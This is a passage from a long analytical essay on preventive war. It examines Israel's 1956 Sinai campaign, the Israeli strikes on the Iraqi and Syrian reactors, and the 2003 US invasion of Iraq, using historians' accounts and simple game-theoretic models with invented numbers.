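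In October 1956 a French general, Maurice Challe, suggested that Israel give Britain and France a pretext for intervening against Egypt. Israel would attack towards the Suez Canal, and Britain and France would then intervene, ostensibly to separate the two armies. Ben-Gurion disliked the idea because Israel would look like the aggressor. He also feared that Egyptian bombers would hit Israeli cities before his partners joined in.

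The three governments met secretly at Sèvres, near Paris, from 22 to 24 October. Ben-Gurion opened with a plan he called "fantastic". Under it, once a pro-Western government had replaced Nasser's, Iraq and Israel would divide Jordan between them, and Israel would take southern Lebanon up to the Litani River and control the Strait of Tiran. He urged the others to take time to consider it, but the French replied that any delay might be fatal.

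Dayan found a compromise. Israel would drop paratroopers at the Mitla Pass, about thirty miles from the canal, and send a mechanised brigade after them, enough to look like a real act of war. Britain and France would start bombing Egypt's airfields within 36 hours. In the meantime, France promised to base fighter aircraft in Israel and send warships to Israeli ports.

The agreement committed Israel to attack on 29 October. Britain and France would then tell both sides to withdraw ten miles from the canal, and tell Egypt to accept a temporary occupation of key positions along it. They expected Egypt to refuse, and would then attack it on 31 October. Shortly before the signing, Peres got France to agree to build a nuclear reactor at Dimona in southern Israel. Shlaim regards the reactor as a bonus, because Ben-Gurion had already decided to fight.

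### Fear of attack and fear of decline

The best evidence of a preventive motive is Ben-Gurion's diary entry for 24 October. He called the plan a "unique opportunity" because two other powers would try to topple Nasser, and Israel would not have to face him alone "while he becomes stronger and conquers all the Arab countries". But he added that the whole Middle East might now change "according to my plan". The entry shows both fear and ambition, but not which mattered more.

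*Democracy and Preventive War* (Levy and Gochal, 2001) examines the campaign as a possible preventive war by a democracy. Levy later cited the campaign as a war for which the preventive motive was necessary but not sufficient. He thinks the motive was stronger because Israeli leaders believed a second round of war was inevitable and had failed to get arms from France or the United States. If he is right, the case counts against the claim that democracies never fight preventive wars. Mordechai Bar-On, who ran Dayan's office and took notes at Sèvres, also traces the war to the arms deal in *The Gates of Gaza*, reviewed in Middle East Quarterly (1995). He had unusual access to the documents, but he had also worked for Dayan, the war's leading advocate.

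The historian Guy Laron challenges a related explanation, that Israel feared an imminent Egyptian attack. In *Logic dictates that they may attack when they feel they can win*, Laron (2009) uses Czechoslovak and Soviet reports to show that the Egyptian army had serious trouble absorbing its new weapons. Israeli military intelligence still judged that army no match for Israel's. Taterová cautions that Laron had only limited access to the Czech archives, but the Israeli assessments matter more here because they are evidence of what Israel's leaders could have known. Shlaim agrees that Israel faced no serious threat of Egyptian attack in October 1956.

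These findings make it hard to call the war preemptive. Israel could still have had a preventive motive if it expected Egypt's weakness to pass. But Egypt's slow progress also gave Israel more time, so fear of decline explains less well why it attacked that autumn.

Laron also gives domestic politics as much weight as outside threats. In *The domestic sources of Israel’s decision to launch the 1956 Sinai campaign* (Laron, 2015), he argues that mass immigration between 1948 and 1951 caused a severe economic crisis. The crisis produced a coalition of Ben-Gurion, the bosses of the ruling Mapai party and the army, who each saw war as a way to advance their own aims. Israel could have answered the arms deal by strengthening its defences instead. The argument helps explain why advocates of war gained influence and why some of them wanted war before the deal, but it explains less well why Ben-Gurion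 held back in 1955.

The Israeli government blamed the campaign on an eight-year "mini-war" along its borders, and many scholars accepted this account, as Tal notes in *Israel's Road to the 1956 War*. The raids were a real grievance, but Dayan was using Israel's reprisals to provoke a larger war, so some of the border violence resulted from his wish to fight.

Ben-Gurion's territorial aims are a stronger rival explanation. At Sèvres he said that the Strait of Tiran was Israel's own Suez Canal and that Israel meant to stay there. He asked Britain and France not to oppose the permanent annexation of eastern Sinai, and he talked to the French prime minister, Guy Mollet, about oil elsewhere in the peninsula. The Israelis also justified the annexation as protection against Egyptian army bases, so their security and territorial motives are hard to separate. But the wish to open the Strait by force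 predated the arms deal.

### Why October 1956?

Israel attacked after French arms deliveries had begun to narrow the gap with Egypt. If Israel had gone to war mainly because it couldn't find arms, their arrival should have made it more willing to wait. Its position was also still improving, because it had not yet learned to use most of the jets it had bought from France. That is partly why French pilots had to help defend Israel.

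But the new arms and allies had made war safer, and the two-period model described earlier shows how that can matter more than a change in the threat. In the second row of its table, a state whose chance of winning would fall from 0.8 to 0.5 preferred peace, worth 1.6, to war, worth 1.5. If allies who will fight only this once raise its present chance to 0.9, war is worth 1.7 and the state attacks, even though its rival is growing no faster than before.

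Israel needed Britain and France more to limit its own losses than to beat Egypt's army. Ben-Gurion would not attack unless someone protected Israeli cities from air attack, and only Britain had heavy bombers close enough to destroy Egypt's air force on the ground.

The date also fits a preventive war, because late 1956 was about the earliest that American analysts had expected Egypt to master its new weapons. But Ben-Gurion did not act as if that deadline worried him much. He had refused to attack a year earlier, when Egypt was weaker, and at Sèvres he asked for more time. Shlaim concludes that Ben-Gurion would have preferred another time, place and method, and joined the attack because he wanted a partnership with the great powers. It was the French who wanted to hurry, because they feared that Eden's opponents at home would stop him.

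The arms deal was still probably necessary for the war that Israel fought. It gave Ben-Gurion a reason to fear a stronger Nasser, and it led Israel to seek weapons from France, which made their later alliance possible. Israel might have fought over the Strait without the deal, since it had been planning to do so. But fear of Egypt's growing strength had not been enough to make Ben-Gurion attack alone.

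### What the campaign achieved

Egypt had reduced its forces in Sinai to prepare for a British and French invasion, and Israel conquered the peninsula in about a week. British and French troops landed on 5 November but stopped two days later under American and Soviet pressure. *A Surprise Out of Zion?* (Bass, 2015) reports that Israel's attack surprised President Dwight Eisenhower's administration, although American intelligence had warned of a preventive war a year earlier.

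Eisenhower then pressed Israel to leave Sinai. He threatened to cut off economic aid, and in February 1957 his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, said the United States would support UN sanctions, as the Washington Institute recounts. Israel withdrew in March. It had to give up its annexation plans, but it received an American guarantee of free shipping to Eilat.

The campaign failed to stop Egypt from growing stronger. Nasser stayed in power and his prestige rose. The Soviet Union gained influence in Egypt, and Golani writes that its backing and weapons encouraged Nasser to provoke another war with Israel in 1967. Quillette's *Reshaping the Middle East* (2026) counts the campaign among three wars that Israel planned in order to rearrange the region, all of which turned out very differently from what the planners expected.

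Shalom (2018) finds that the Sinai campaign greatly strengthened the belief that the Arab states were too weak to confront Israel, but that this deterrence began to erode after Ben-Gurion resigned in June 1963. On 26 May 1967 Nasser told his troops in Sinai that Egypt's forces were now sufficient. He had just closed the Strait of Tiran again, ten years after Israel gave up Sinai in return for the strait staying open.

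## Did bombing the Iraqi and Syrian reactors work?

On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s bombed a French-built nuclear reactor near Baghdad, and on 6 September 2007 eight Israeli jets bombed a reactor of North Korean design in the Syrian desert. Neither reactor had started running. Israel wanted no territory this time, and neither country was close to having a bomb, so the motive is clearer than in 1956. Israeli leaders feared what Iraq and Syria might be able to do later. Whether the strikes worked is harder to say, and scholars still disagree about Iraq.

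### Why one building was worth a raid

A nuclear weapon needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Plutonium forms in uranium inside a running reactor, and chemists can then separate it. A reactor sold for research can therefore become the first stage of a weapons programme.

Reactors are large, take years to build and are hard to hide once someone is looking. Fuhrmann notes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that the Iraqi and Syrian programs each had one main chokepoint, so Israel could set either back by destroying a single site.

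The attacker also has to strike before the reactor starts running, because bombing it afterward could spread radioactive material. Yadlin (2018) writes in *The Begin Doctrine* that other countries will see little justification for an attack early in a project, when it is feasible, and that by the time they see enough, the reactor will be running and it will be too late. Amos Yadlin flew in the 1981 raid and headed Israeli military intelligence in 2007, so he knows both cases well but is not a neutral judge of them.

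### The raid on Osirak

Iraq began to consider nuclear weapons in 1971 because it feared that Israel had them, according to Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* (2005). It had already promised not to build any by signing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). In the mid-1970s it asked France for a type of reactor that produces plutonium efficiently. France instead sold it a less suitable research reactor, known as Osirak, which inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would monitor. Saddam Hussein, then Iraq's vice-president, publicly called the purchase the first step towards "an Arab atomic weapon".

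Israel first tried other ways of stopping the project. It failed to persuade France and the United States to halt construction, and in 1977 it asked Iran about a joint attack, but Iran was not interested. In the spring of 1979 Israeli agents bombed the reactor core as it awaited shipment in the French port of La Seyne-sur-Mer, damaging but not destroying it (Fields, *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*, 2025). Iran changed its mind after Iraq invaded it in September 1980. Two Iranian Phantoms bombed the site on 30 September, but the CIA judged that they had hit "only secondary buildings".

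Israeli leaders disagreed about what to do next. Some ministers preferred more sabotage to an air raid. At one point the heads of military intelligence and the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, pressed Prime Minister Menachem Begin to call off the attack because the danger had become less urgent. Yadlin lists the main arguments against such strikes. The mission might fail, as the American attempt to rescue hostages in Tehran had in 1980, or it might bring sanctions or a war. The hostile regime might fall if Israel waited. An attack would at best delay a determined government for a few years, and might even lead it to speed up its work.

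Begin went ahead before the reactor was finished, although France had already delivered the first fuel. The attack lasted less than two minutes and killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. The Israeli government had decided not to claim responsibility, but Begin claimed it anyway, apparently because an election was coming. He said that without the raid "another Holocaust would have happened", and that Israel would not let any enemy develop weapons of mass destruction to use against it. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why Israel’s security doctrine won’t help it achieve strategic stability* (2025) traces the Begin doctrine to this statement.

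The raid surprised President Ronald Reagan's administration, although Israel had given the previous administration clear signs that it meant to attack. Under American law, Israel could use its F-16s against its neighbours only in self-defence, so Washington suspended the delivery of more jets. Within days, however, Secretary of State Alexander Haig proposed condemning Israel harshly but not punishing it, according to the Wilson Center's *The Israeli Raid Against the Iraqi Reactor*. The UN Security Council condemned the raid on 19 June. The General Assembly did so in November by 109 votes to 2 (Israel and the United States), with 34 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *Israel's Airstrike on Syria's Reactor*. Yadlin considers the overall response fairly moderate because the sanctions were brief.

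### Did the raid delay an Iraqi bomb?

Israel claimed that the raid had set Iraq back by at least a decade. Many American officials later credited the raid with sparing them a nuclear-armed enemy in the 1991 Gulf War. Reiter thinks the political analyst Jeremy Tamsett has made the best case for this view. Tamsett argues that Iraq had planned to use plutonium, and that losing the reactor forced it to enrich uranium instead, which it had still not mastered when the war began.

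Reiter argues that Osirak would probably not have given Iraq a bomb. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium. The CIA estimated that the reactor could produce about 1 kilogram a year, the Iraqis about 2, the French about 4 and the Israelis about 8. The US Congressional Research Service thought that Iraq would most likely need 10 to 30 years to make enough for one weapon, even if it evaded every inspection. Evading them would have been difficult because French technicians worked at the site every day, and making plutonium would have used up extra fuel, which France could have stopped supplying. France also wanted to switch Iraq to a new fuel that was much less useful for weapons. Declassified American documents suggest that the European builders had already contained the danger, as The Independent reported in *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam's nuclear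 ambitions* (2021).

These safeguards had gaps. Iraq kept IAEA inspectors out for a few months after the Iranian raid, and it had agreed to let French technicians inspect the site only until 1989. If Iraq had expelled the inspectors and technicians once the reactor was running, Israel would have had a better justification for attacking, but the attack would have been more dangerous. But Iraq depended on France for fuel, so it could not have run the reactor for long on its own.

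Reiter also argues that the raid made Saddam try harder to get a nuclear weapon. In September 1981, Saddam brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, who had been in prison since 1979. He told Jafar that Iraq would need something to deter Israel, and had him start building a weapon in secret. Iraq stayed in the NPT on Jafar's advice, so that inspectors could confirm that Osirak was in ruins while he worked elsewhere. Reiter reports that the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. According to the Institute for Public Accuracy, Imad Khadduri, another Iraqi nuclear scientist, says that he and his colleagues had been unwilling to work on a weapon before 1981, but that the bombing made them angry enough to do it.

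Reiter's figures are less reliable than they look. They come from Jafar's memoirs and from Khidhir Hamza, a defector whom a former weapons inspector accused of exaggerating and Saddam's son-in-law called a liar. Reiter does not say which years they cover. Some of the growth would probably have happened without the raid, because the Iranian revolution had already increased Saddam's interest in a bomb and Iraq launched a crash programme after invading Kuwait in 1990. The claim that the programme became larger and more secret has better support than the figures, since several Iraqi scientists describe the change.

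Using new Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer finds in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the raid triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq to take a harder and slower technical route. In a Belfer Center policy brief, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, she adds that Iraq wanted to learn skills at Osirak that it could use later in a better-suited reactor outside international monitoring, and had not intended to make its plutonium at Osirak itself. On this account, Israel was right to suspect Iraq's long-term intentions but overestimated what this reactor could do.

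By 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge, a machine for enriching uranium, and planned to build a thousand. Jafar expected to have enough material for a bomb in 1993 or 1994. The Gulf War interrupted this work, and UN inspectors then found and dismantled the programme. Iraq's failure to get a bomb by 1991 is therefore weak evidence that the raid worked. According to Reiter, Iraqi scientists had not by then solved the problems of designing a weapon, which they would have faced whichever material they used.

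We cannot know whether Saddam would have started a secret programme later if Israel had left Osirak alone. If so, the raid only brought it forward. But there is little evidence that the raid gained Israel much time, and fairly good evidence that it made Saddam more determined.

### How Israel found the Syrian reactor

In the summer of 2006 Israeli military intelligence noticed an isolated building at a site usually called Al Kibar, near Deir ez-Zor in north-eastern Syria. By November its analysts thought the building was probably nuclear, but the Mossad's director, Meir Dagan, doubted that Syria had the expertise to build a reactor. *When Israel Destroyed Syria's Nuclear Reactor* (Wertman, 2022) describes this disagreement, drawing on interviews with the participants. In early March 2007 Mossad agents copied files from the computer of Ibrahim Othman, the head of Syria's atomic energy commission,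 while he was at a meeting in Vienna. The files showed that Syria was building a near copy of North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon.

Prime Minister Ehud Olmert wanted the reactor destroyed before it began operating, and his advisers thought it could start that autumn. The site was close to the Euphrates, and Israel's atomic energy committee warned that bombing a running reactor could endanger millions of people. Israel had just fought a damaging war in Lebanon and did not want another with Syria, so Olmert asked President George W. Bush to destroy the reactor.

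Vice President Dick Cheney favoured bombing the Syrian reactor. Secretary of Defense Robert Gates and Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice feared a regional war, and Rice wanted to demand inspections through the IAEA and then go to the Security Council. Bush chose diplomacy. He later wrote that the mission would have been easy, but that bombing a sovereign country without warning or an announced justification "would create severe blowback". He was also cautious because the United States had failed to find the weapons Iraq was supposed to have in 2003. Wertman writes that the CIA doubted the Israeli reports, but according to Daily Alert, Elliott Abrams, who was on Bush's National Security Council staff, recalled that American intelligence had confirmed them.

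Olmert rejected Bush's decision when they spoke on 13 July. The JC's *Israel had never admitted to the 2007 air strike deep inside Syria* explains that Israeli officials feared diplomatic pressure would lead Syria to finish the reactor faster and surround it with anti-aircraft batteries. By Olmert's account, Bush promised not to get in Israel's way.

Ehud Barak, who had become defence minister in June, agreed that the reactor had to be destroyed but wanted to wait for a better plan. He complained that one of the two plans he had seen might leave the reactor standing and that the other would probably start a war. Some colleagues suspected he hoped Olmert would have to resign over Lebanon, leaving Barak to take credit for the strike. At a cabinet meeting on 1 August, Barak silenced a general who was about to recommend an early strike, so Olmert took the general's notes and read them out.

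Israeli commandos then collected soil from the site, and it contained traces of uranium. On 4 September Israel's embassy in Washington reported that an American journalist was asking about a Syrian reactor, so ministers feared the secret would soon come out. The security cabinet approved the strike the next day with one abstention, and the jets took off that night. They dropped 17 tons of explosives and killed between ten and three dozen workers, according to an estimate quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *'New Yorker' reveals details of Syria reactor strike*.

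### Why Syria did not retaliate or rebuild

Israel said nothing about the attack and stopped its newspapers from reporting it. Yadlin says this silence was meant to give Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, "room for denial". Assad had hidden the reactor in violation of the NPT, so he had his own reasons to avoid attention. If Israel did not boast, he could pretend that nothing much had happened. Syria announced that its air defences had driven off some Israeli aircraft.

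The CIA had predicted an all-out war if the United States bombed the Syrian reactor, and its then director, Michael Hayden, later admitted to Ynet that his analysts had been wrong. Israel did not officially confirm its strike until March 2018 (Shalom and Mintzer 2018, *Can Israel Still Count on the 'Begin Doctrine' to Stop Nuclear Threats?*). Assad might have held back even without this silence, knowing that Syria would probably lose a war, but staying silent did Israel little harm.

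Syria did not rebuild. The civil war, which Yadlin credits, can explain this only from 2011 on. For the three and a half years before that, a better explanation is that Syria could not build a reactor by itself. It had relied on North Korean help, which would have been harder to conceal a second time. Syria bulldozed the ruins to hide the plant, but IAEA inspectors found traces of uranium there in 2008. Assad was also denying that the reactor had existed, so he could hardly replace it openly.

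The case that the Syrian strike worked is therefore much stronger than the case for the Iraqi one. The Islamic State later captured the area around the Syrian site, so the strike also kept it from seizing the reactor, a benefit that nobody in the 2007 debate could have counted on.

### Do such attacks usually delay a programme?

*Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) examines 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. Peacetime attacks delayed the target's programme, but only modestly. Attacks made during a war between the two states were less effective, because the attackers often missed or did not know where the important sites were. During the Second World War, for example, the Allies made several attacks on a plant in Norway that supplied Germany's nuclear programme. The first attempt failed, and a raid with hundreds of bombs in 1943 set production back by only a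 few months.

The more encouraging result rests on very few cases. Fuhrmann and Kreps's *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2012) counts only two peacetime strikes since 1941, on Iraq and Syria. Israel chose both targets partly because they were easy to destroy, so these strikes are a poor guide to attacks on larger programmes. France also made the strike on Iraq more effective by refusing to rebuild Osirak, which Iraq could not replace without a foreign supplier.

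Kreps and Fuhrmann found the same tension as Yadlin. The attacks that caused delay came long before the target could have built a weapon, when an attack is hardest to justify under international law.

Braut-Hegghammer considers it plausible that the effect of a strike depends on how advanced the target's nuclear program is. Under this hypothesis, a country at an early stage may decide that starting again is too expensive, while one that can already make its own nuclear material can rebuild faster, and its officials are more committed to continuing. This fits Syria well but Iraq less well, because Iraq was also at an early stage in 1981 and still had the money and scientists to try another route.

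### When is the delay worth the risk?

In the two-period model described earlier, one war settles the matter for good. A strike on a reactor may not, so the attacker has to consider how likely the strike is to succeed, how long success would delay the bomb, how much damage retaliation would do, and how likely the target is to rebuild in secret with more determination.

Suppose, using invented numbers throughout, that the target would have a bomb in 10 years without an attack. A strike has an 80 per cent chance of destroying the reactor, which would delay the bomb by 5 years. A failed strike would cause no delay, so the expected delay is 0.8 × 5, or 4 years. If the attacker dislikes the likely retaliation as much as losing 1 year of delay, the strike is worth a net 3 years and looks like a good choice.

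Now add the chance that the target responds with a larger secret programme that does not need the reactor and produces a bomb in 7 years, whether or not the strike succeeded. That is 3 years sooner than if the attacker had done nothing. If T is the number of years to a bomb without an attack, p the chance of success, D the delay from success, q the chance of a determined secret effort, S the years that effort would take, and C the cost of retaliation in years, then

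net gain = (1 − q) × p × D − q × (T − S) − C.

| Chance of a determined secret effort (q) | Expected years to a bomb | Change from not attacking | Net gain after retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14.0 | +4.0 | +3.0 |
| 30% | 11.9 | +1.9 | +0.9 |
| 60% | 9.8 | −0.2 | −1.2 |

In the last row, the strike brings the bomb slightly closer on average, even though it is as likely to destroy the reactor as in the rows above. With these numbers, the strike stops being worthwhile once the chance of a determined secret effort exceeds about 43 per cent.

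Israel's strikes on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 differed mainly in this last risk. Iraq had oil money, a large group of scientists and a leader who already wanted a weapon, while Syria had little domestic expertise. This difference is clearer now than it was then. A government about to attack is prone to underestimate the risk because its planners know far more about the target than about how the other side will react.

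The formula also treats every year of delay as equally valuable. Ford, who studied the Osirak decision for the US Air Force, concludes that such strikes can at best gain time for other policies. A delay is worth more if the attacker can use it to negotiate, cut off supplies or wait for a change of government. In Iraq's case, the time gained ended with Saddam's invasion of Kuwait, which had nothing to do with the raid.

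Bombing again can stop a country from rebuilding only if the attacker can find the new sites. Iraq had learned from Soviet intelligence how to disguise and disperse its facilities, and some survived the American bombing of 1991 because the United States did not know they existed. Uranium enrichment facilities, which Iraq turned to after losing Osirak and Iran later chose, are also easier to spread out and bury than a reactor.

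## Was the 2003 invasion of Iraq a preventive war?

The United States invaded Iraq on 20 March 2003, with Britain as its main partner. President George W. Bush's administration argued that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction (WMD), meaning nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and that he might use them or pass them to terrorists. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had no stockpiles of biological or chemical weapons, so if the invasion was a preventive war, the growth in power it was meant to prevent was not happening.

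### The Bush Doctrine

The administration announced its reasoning well before the war. Bush (2002), in *Graduation Speech at West Point*, told army cadets that the threat of retaliation meant nothing to terrorists with no country to defend. He said containment would also fail if "unbalanced dictators" could put weapons of mass destruction on missiles or secretly give them to terrorist allies. He argued that Americans could not wait for threats "to fully materialize" and had to be ready for "pre-emptive action". He did not name Iraq, but *Bush's Big Speech*, in the Washington Examiner, linked the speech to Iraq at the time.

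That September the administration made the idea official in its National Security Strategy. The chapter *Prevent Our Enemies from Threatening Us, Our Allies, and Our Friends* acknowledged that lawyers had often accepted preemption only against an imminent threat, such as an army visibly preparing to attack. It proposed to "adapt the concept of imminent threat" because terrorists and hostile states could hide their weapons and use them without warning. The United States would therefore act "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place" of an enemy's attack.

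A government that does not know when or where its enemy will attack, or whether the enemy has the weapons yet, has no grounds for a preemptive attack in the usual sense. The White House used "preemption" mostly to mean prevention. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Bush and Preventive War* (2007) noted that all presidents had reserved the right to preempt an urgent threat, but Bush also claimed a right to disarm an enemy that might become dangerous later. DVIDS's *U.S. National Security Strategy Based on American Values*, a US military news item, also confused the two ideas. It defined pre-emption as attacking a threat before it materialises, but gave as its classic case Israel's 1967 attack on an Egyptian army that was "poised to attack".

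### Why the word mattered in law

In 1837 British forces crossed into American territory and burned the *Caroline*, a steamboat that was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, answered that a state could use such force only against a threat so imminent that it left no time for other measures. Gray (2007), in *The Implications of Preemptive and Preventive War Doctrines*, contrasts this test with the view of the American lawyer Elihu Root, who argued in 1914 that a state may act early enough to protect itself. Gray thinks Root was claiming a right to preventive war.

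The text of the United Nations Charter of 1945 is stricter, forbidding states to use force against each other without the Security Council's authorisation, except in self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers think a state may still strike first if it meets Webster's test, but the administration could not easily claim that the invasion of Iraq met it while also arguing that imminence needed a new meaning.

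Gray nevertheless calls prevention "legal, or legal enough", because the Charter recognises an inherent right of self-defence and, in his view, does not require a state to wait until it is attacked. He concedes that on this reading the law does not constrain a state's decision to go to war. That is a good reason to doubt the reading, since the Charter's drafters plainly meant to constrain that decision.

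The administration spoke of preemption, and so drew on the legitimacy of a right that few people dispute. But Charles Duelfer, a former UN inspector who led the later stages of the American search for weapons in Iraq, writes in *Finding the Truth* that the administration centred its case for war on Iraq's failure to comply with UN resolutions on its weapons.

### What the administration believed and what Iraq had

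In October 2002 American intelligence agencies hurriedly drafted an estimate of Iraq's weapons. They judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. They expected that it would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on the nuclear programme.

The agencies had little direct knowledge of Iraq. The United States had not had diplomatic relations with it for over a decade, and Duelfer writes that analysts had come to depend on data from UN inspectors instead of developing their own sources. The inspectors left in December 1998, just before four days of American bombing, and Iraq did not let them back for nearly four years. The analysts also knew that Iraq had deceived inspectors before. It had started a secret nuclear programme after Israel bombed its reactor in 1981,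 and in 1995, after a senior official defected, it admitted that it had hidden missiles.

So it was reasonable to suspect that Iraq still had something to hide, and governments that opposed the war suspected it too. The administration's use of intelligence is harder to defend. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq* (2023) summarises the argument of Paul Pillar, a former CIA analyst, that officials used intelligence agencies to collect evidence for a policy they already favoured.

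After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, with a staff of about 1,600, searched suspect sites and questioned hundreds of Iraqis, including Saddam. It published its findings in the *Comprehensive Report of the Special Advisor to the DCI on Iraq's WMD* (2004), usually called the Duelfer report. The group found no evidence of a concerted effort to restart the nuclear programme, and judged that Iraq's ability to do so had steadily decayed. Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991, apart from a few abandoned munitions, and had given up its biological programme by 1996. But it kept some useful skills and equipment. The group thought Iraq could probably have produced large quantities of mustard gas within three to six months, and Iraq was developing missiles that exceeded the UN's range limit of 150 kilometres.

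The report is less reassuring about Saddam's intentions. Its first set of findings, *Regime Strategic Intent*, concludes that he wanted to recreate his weapons once the UN lifted its economic sanctions, and that by the end of 1999 Iraq was close to escaping the sanctions in practice. The Arms Control Association reports that Bush defended the invasion in October 2004 by saying that Saddam had kept the knowledge, means and intent. But Saddam had no written plan, and the evidence of his intentions comes largely from prisoners who feared prosecution. The same findings suggest that sanctions restrained him. His first goal was to end them, and he held back from restarting any programme because discovery would have kept them in place.

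### Why Iraq did not clear up the doubt

Saddam feared Iran more than an American invasion. He believed that chemical weapons had stopped Iranian offensives during the war of 1980–88, and that his arsenal had deterred the American-led coalition from marching on Baghdad in 1991. RFE/RL reports Duelfer's finding that, after giving up the weapons, Saddam was deliberately ambiguous about whether he still had them, mainly to deter Iran. Duelfer also found that many senior Iraqi officers were unsure until late 2002 whether their country had such weapons.

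Saddam Hussein also had trouble proving the truth about Iraq's weapons when he tried. Iraq had destroyed much of its arsenal secretly, so the UN could not verify its later account. Iraq readmitted inspectors in November 2002 and began destroying its prohibited Al Samud II missiles the following March, but its formal weapons declaration was incomplete and mostly repeated old material. On 7 March 2003, less than two weeks before the invasion, Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme.

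Debs and Monteiro (2013), in *What Caused the Iraq War*, argue that Saddam took a risk but was not irrational. He hoped that France or Russia would prevent an attack, and that if they failed, American casualties would turn the public against the war.

### How uncertainty can lead to a mistaken war

In the two-period model described earlier, one state simply grows stronger. Political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro instead let the weaker state choose whether to arm. Building nuclear weapons costs the weaker state money now and adds to its power only later, so the stronger state has time to attack before the weapons are ready.

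Suppose first that the stronger state can see what its rival is doing. If a nuclear-armed rival would harm the stronger state more than a war would, both states know that it will attack as soon as the rival starts building nuclear weapons. The weaker state would pay for weapons and then lose a war before it could use them, so it does not start. In this version of the model there is no war, however large the possible shift in power.

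Now suppose that the stronger state cannot see its rival's choice. The rival may hope to finish a weapon in secret, and if it decides not to build one, it cannot prove this. The stronger state has to act on a guess. Let c be the cost of war, L the harm it would suffer from a nuclear-armed rival, and q the probability that the rival is arming. If war would certainly remove the danger and this is the last chance to fight, the stronger state does better to attack when

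q × L > c, or q > c / L.

The more harm it fears, the less evidence it needs. The numbers below are invented.

| Situation | Cost of war (c) | Feared harm (L) | Probability needed to attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate fear | 10 | 20 | 50% |
| Greater fear | 10 | 100 | 10% |
| Extreme fear | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Greater fear, costlier war | 50 | 100 | 50% |

The third row resembles the "one percent doctrine" attributed to Vice President Dick Cheney, under which the government should treat an unlikely catastrophe as if it were certain.

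A simplified version of the game shows why such wars can often be mistakes. If the weaker state never armed, the stronger one would never attack, but then the weaker state could arm safely. If it always armed, the stronger state would always attack. Neither can settle on a predictable policy, so the weaker state arms just often enough that its rival does equally well by attacking or holding back, which in the second row is 10 per cent of the time. Because the stronger state cannot see this choice, nine out of ten of its attacks hit a country that is not arming. Better information would prevent many of these wars, which is also relevant to AI projects whose progress outsiders cannot see.

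Debs and Monteiro use this reasoning to explain the timing and the target. The attacks of 11 September 2001 made American leaders fear Iraqi weapons more and trust their intelligence agencies less to give timely warning. Iraq also looked easy to defeat, because it had lost quickly in 1991. North Korea had a more advanced nuclear programme, but it could have inflicted heavy losses on the United States and its allies with conventional weapons. The United States already had few good military options against North Korea, so a North Korean bomb would have changed less.

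### Were American leaders calculating or deceiving themselves?

The political scientist David Lake agrees with much of this but doubts that rational calculation explains the war. He argues in *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory* (2010) that both governments deluded themselves. The Bush administration thought Saddam was uniquely evil, so no promise from him could have satisfied it.

In his reply to Debs and Monteiro, Lake argues that the administration was not weighing probabilities in 2002, because everyone in it was convinced that Iraq was developing WMD. Debs and Monteiro answer that officials were not sure Iraq was arming, but could not rule it out or count on detecting it in time. The two sides are partly talking about different weapons. The administration was confident that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and prepared its troops to face them. A nuclear weapon was the real threshold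 shift, because it could have made Saddam safe from invasion, but the evidence for a nuclear program was weaker and the intelligence agencies disagreed about it. Debs and Monteiro's model therefore fits the nuclear fear better than the rest of the case for war.

Lake's objection about costs is stronger. The administration measured success by Saddam's removal and did not seriously consider the anarchy that might follow or the cost of governing Iraq. In the table, raising the cost of war from 10 to 50 raises the required probability from 10 to 50 per cent. A government that ignores most of the cost will therefore attack on evidence that is too weak. Lake suspects the neglect may have been deliberate, because an honest estimate would have reduced public support.

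Debs and Monteiro also concede that their theory cannot explain why the administration thought an Iraqi bomb would be so harmful. Much of the fear was that Saddam would give a weapon to terrorists. Under Levy's narrow definition, this is not a fear of relative decline, since it would have applied even if Iraq's own army had stayed as weak as before. The strictly preventive motive was the fear that a nuclear-armed Iraq could act more freely against its neighbours and that nobody could then remove its government.

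Douglas Feith, the under secretary of defense for policy, later defended the war's timing by arguing that sanctions were failing and that Saddam would be more dangerous without them, so if the United States was likely to fight him again, it should do so while he was still weak. The Duelfer report gives some support to the claims about sanctions. But by early 2003 inspectors were back in Iraq and a large American force was next door, so Iraq's prospects of rearming were worse than they had been in 2000. Feith's argument explains why American leaders expected their position to worsen in the long run, but not why they could not have given the inspectors several more months.

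### Other reasons to invade

Some officials had wanted to remove Saddam for years. Congress made regime change official policy in 1998, and several future members of the administration publicly called for it, but they could not bring about an invasion at the time. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq* notes that few analysts can imagine the invasion without the September 11 attacks, even though Iraq had no part in them. The attacks increased the fear of future threats, but they also made the public more willing to accept a war that some officials already wanted. *Why the Bush Administration Invaded Iraq* (2008) holds that the administration simply asserted a connection between Iraq and the attacks to win support.

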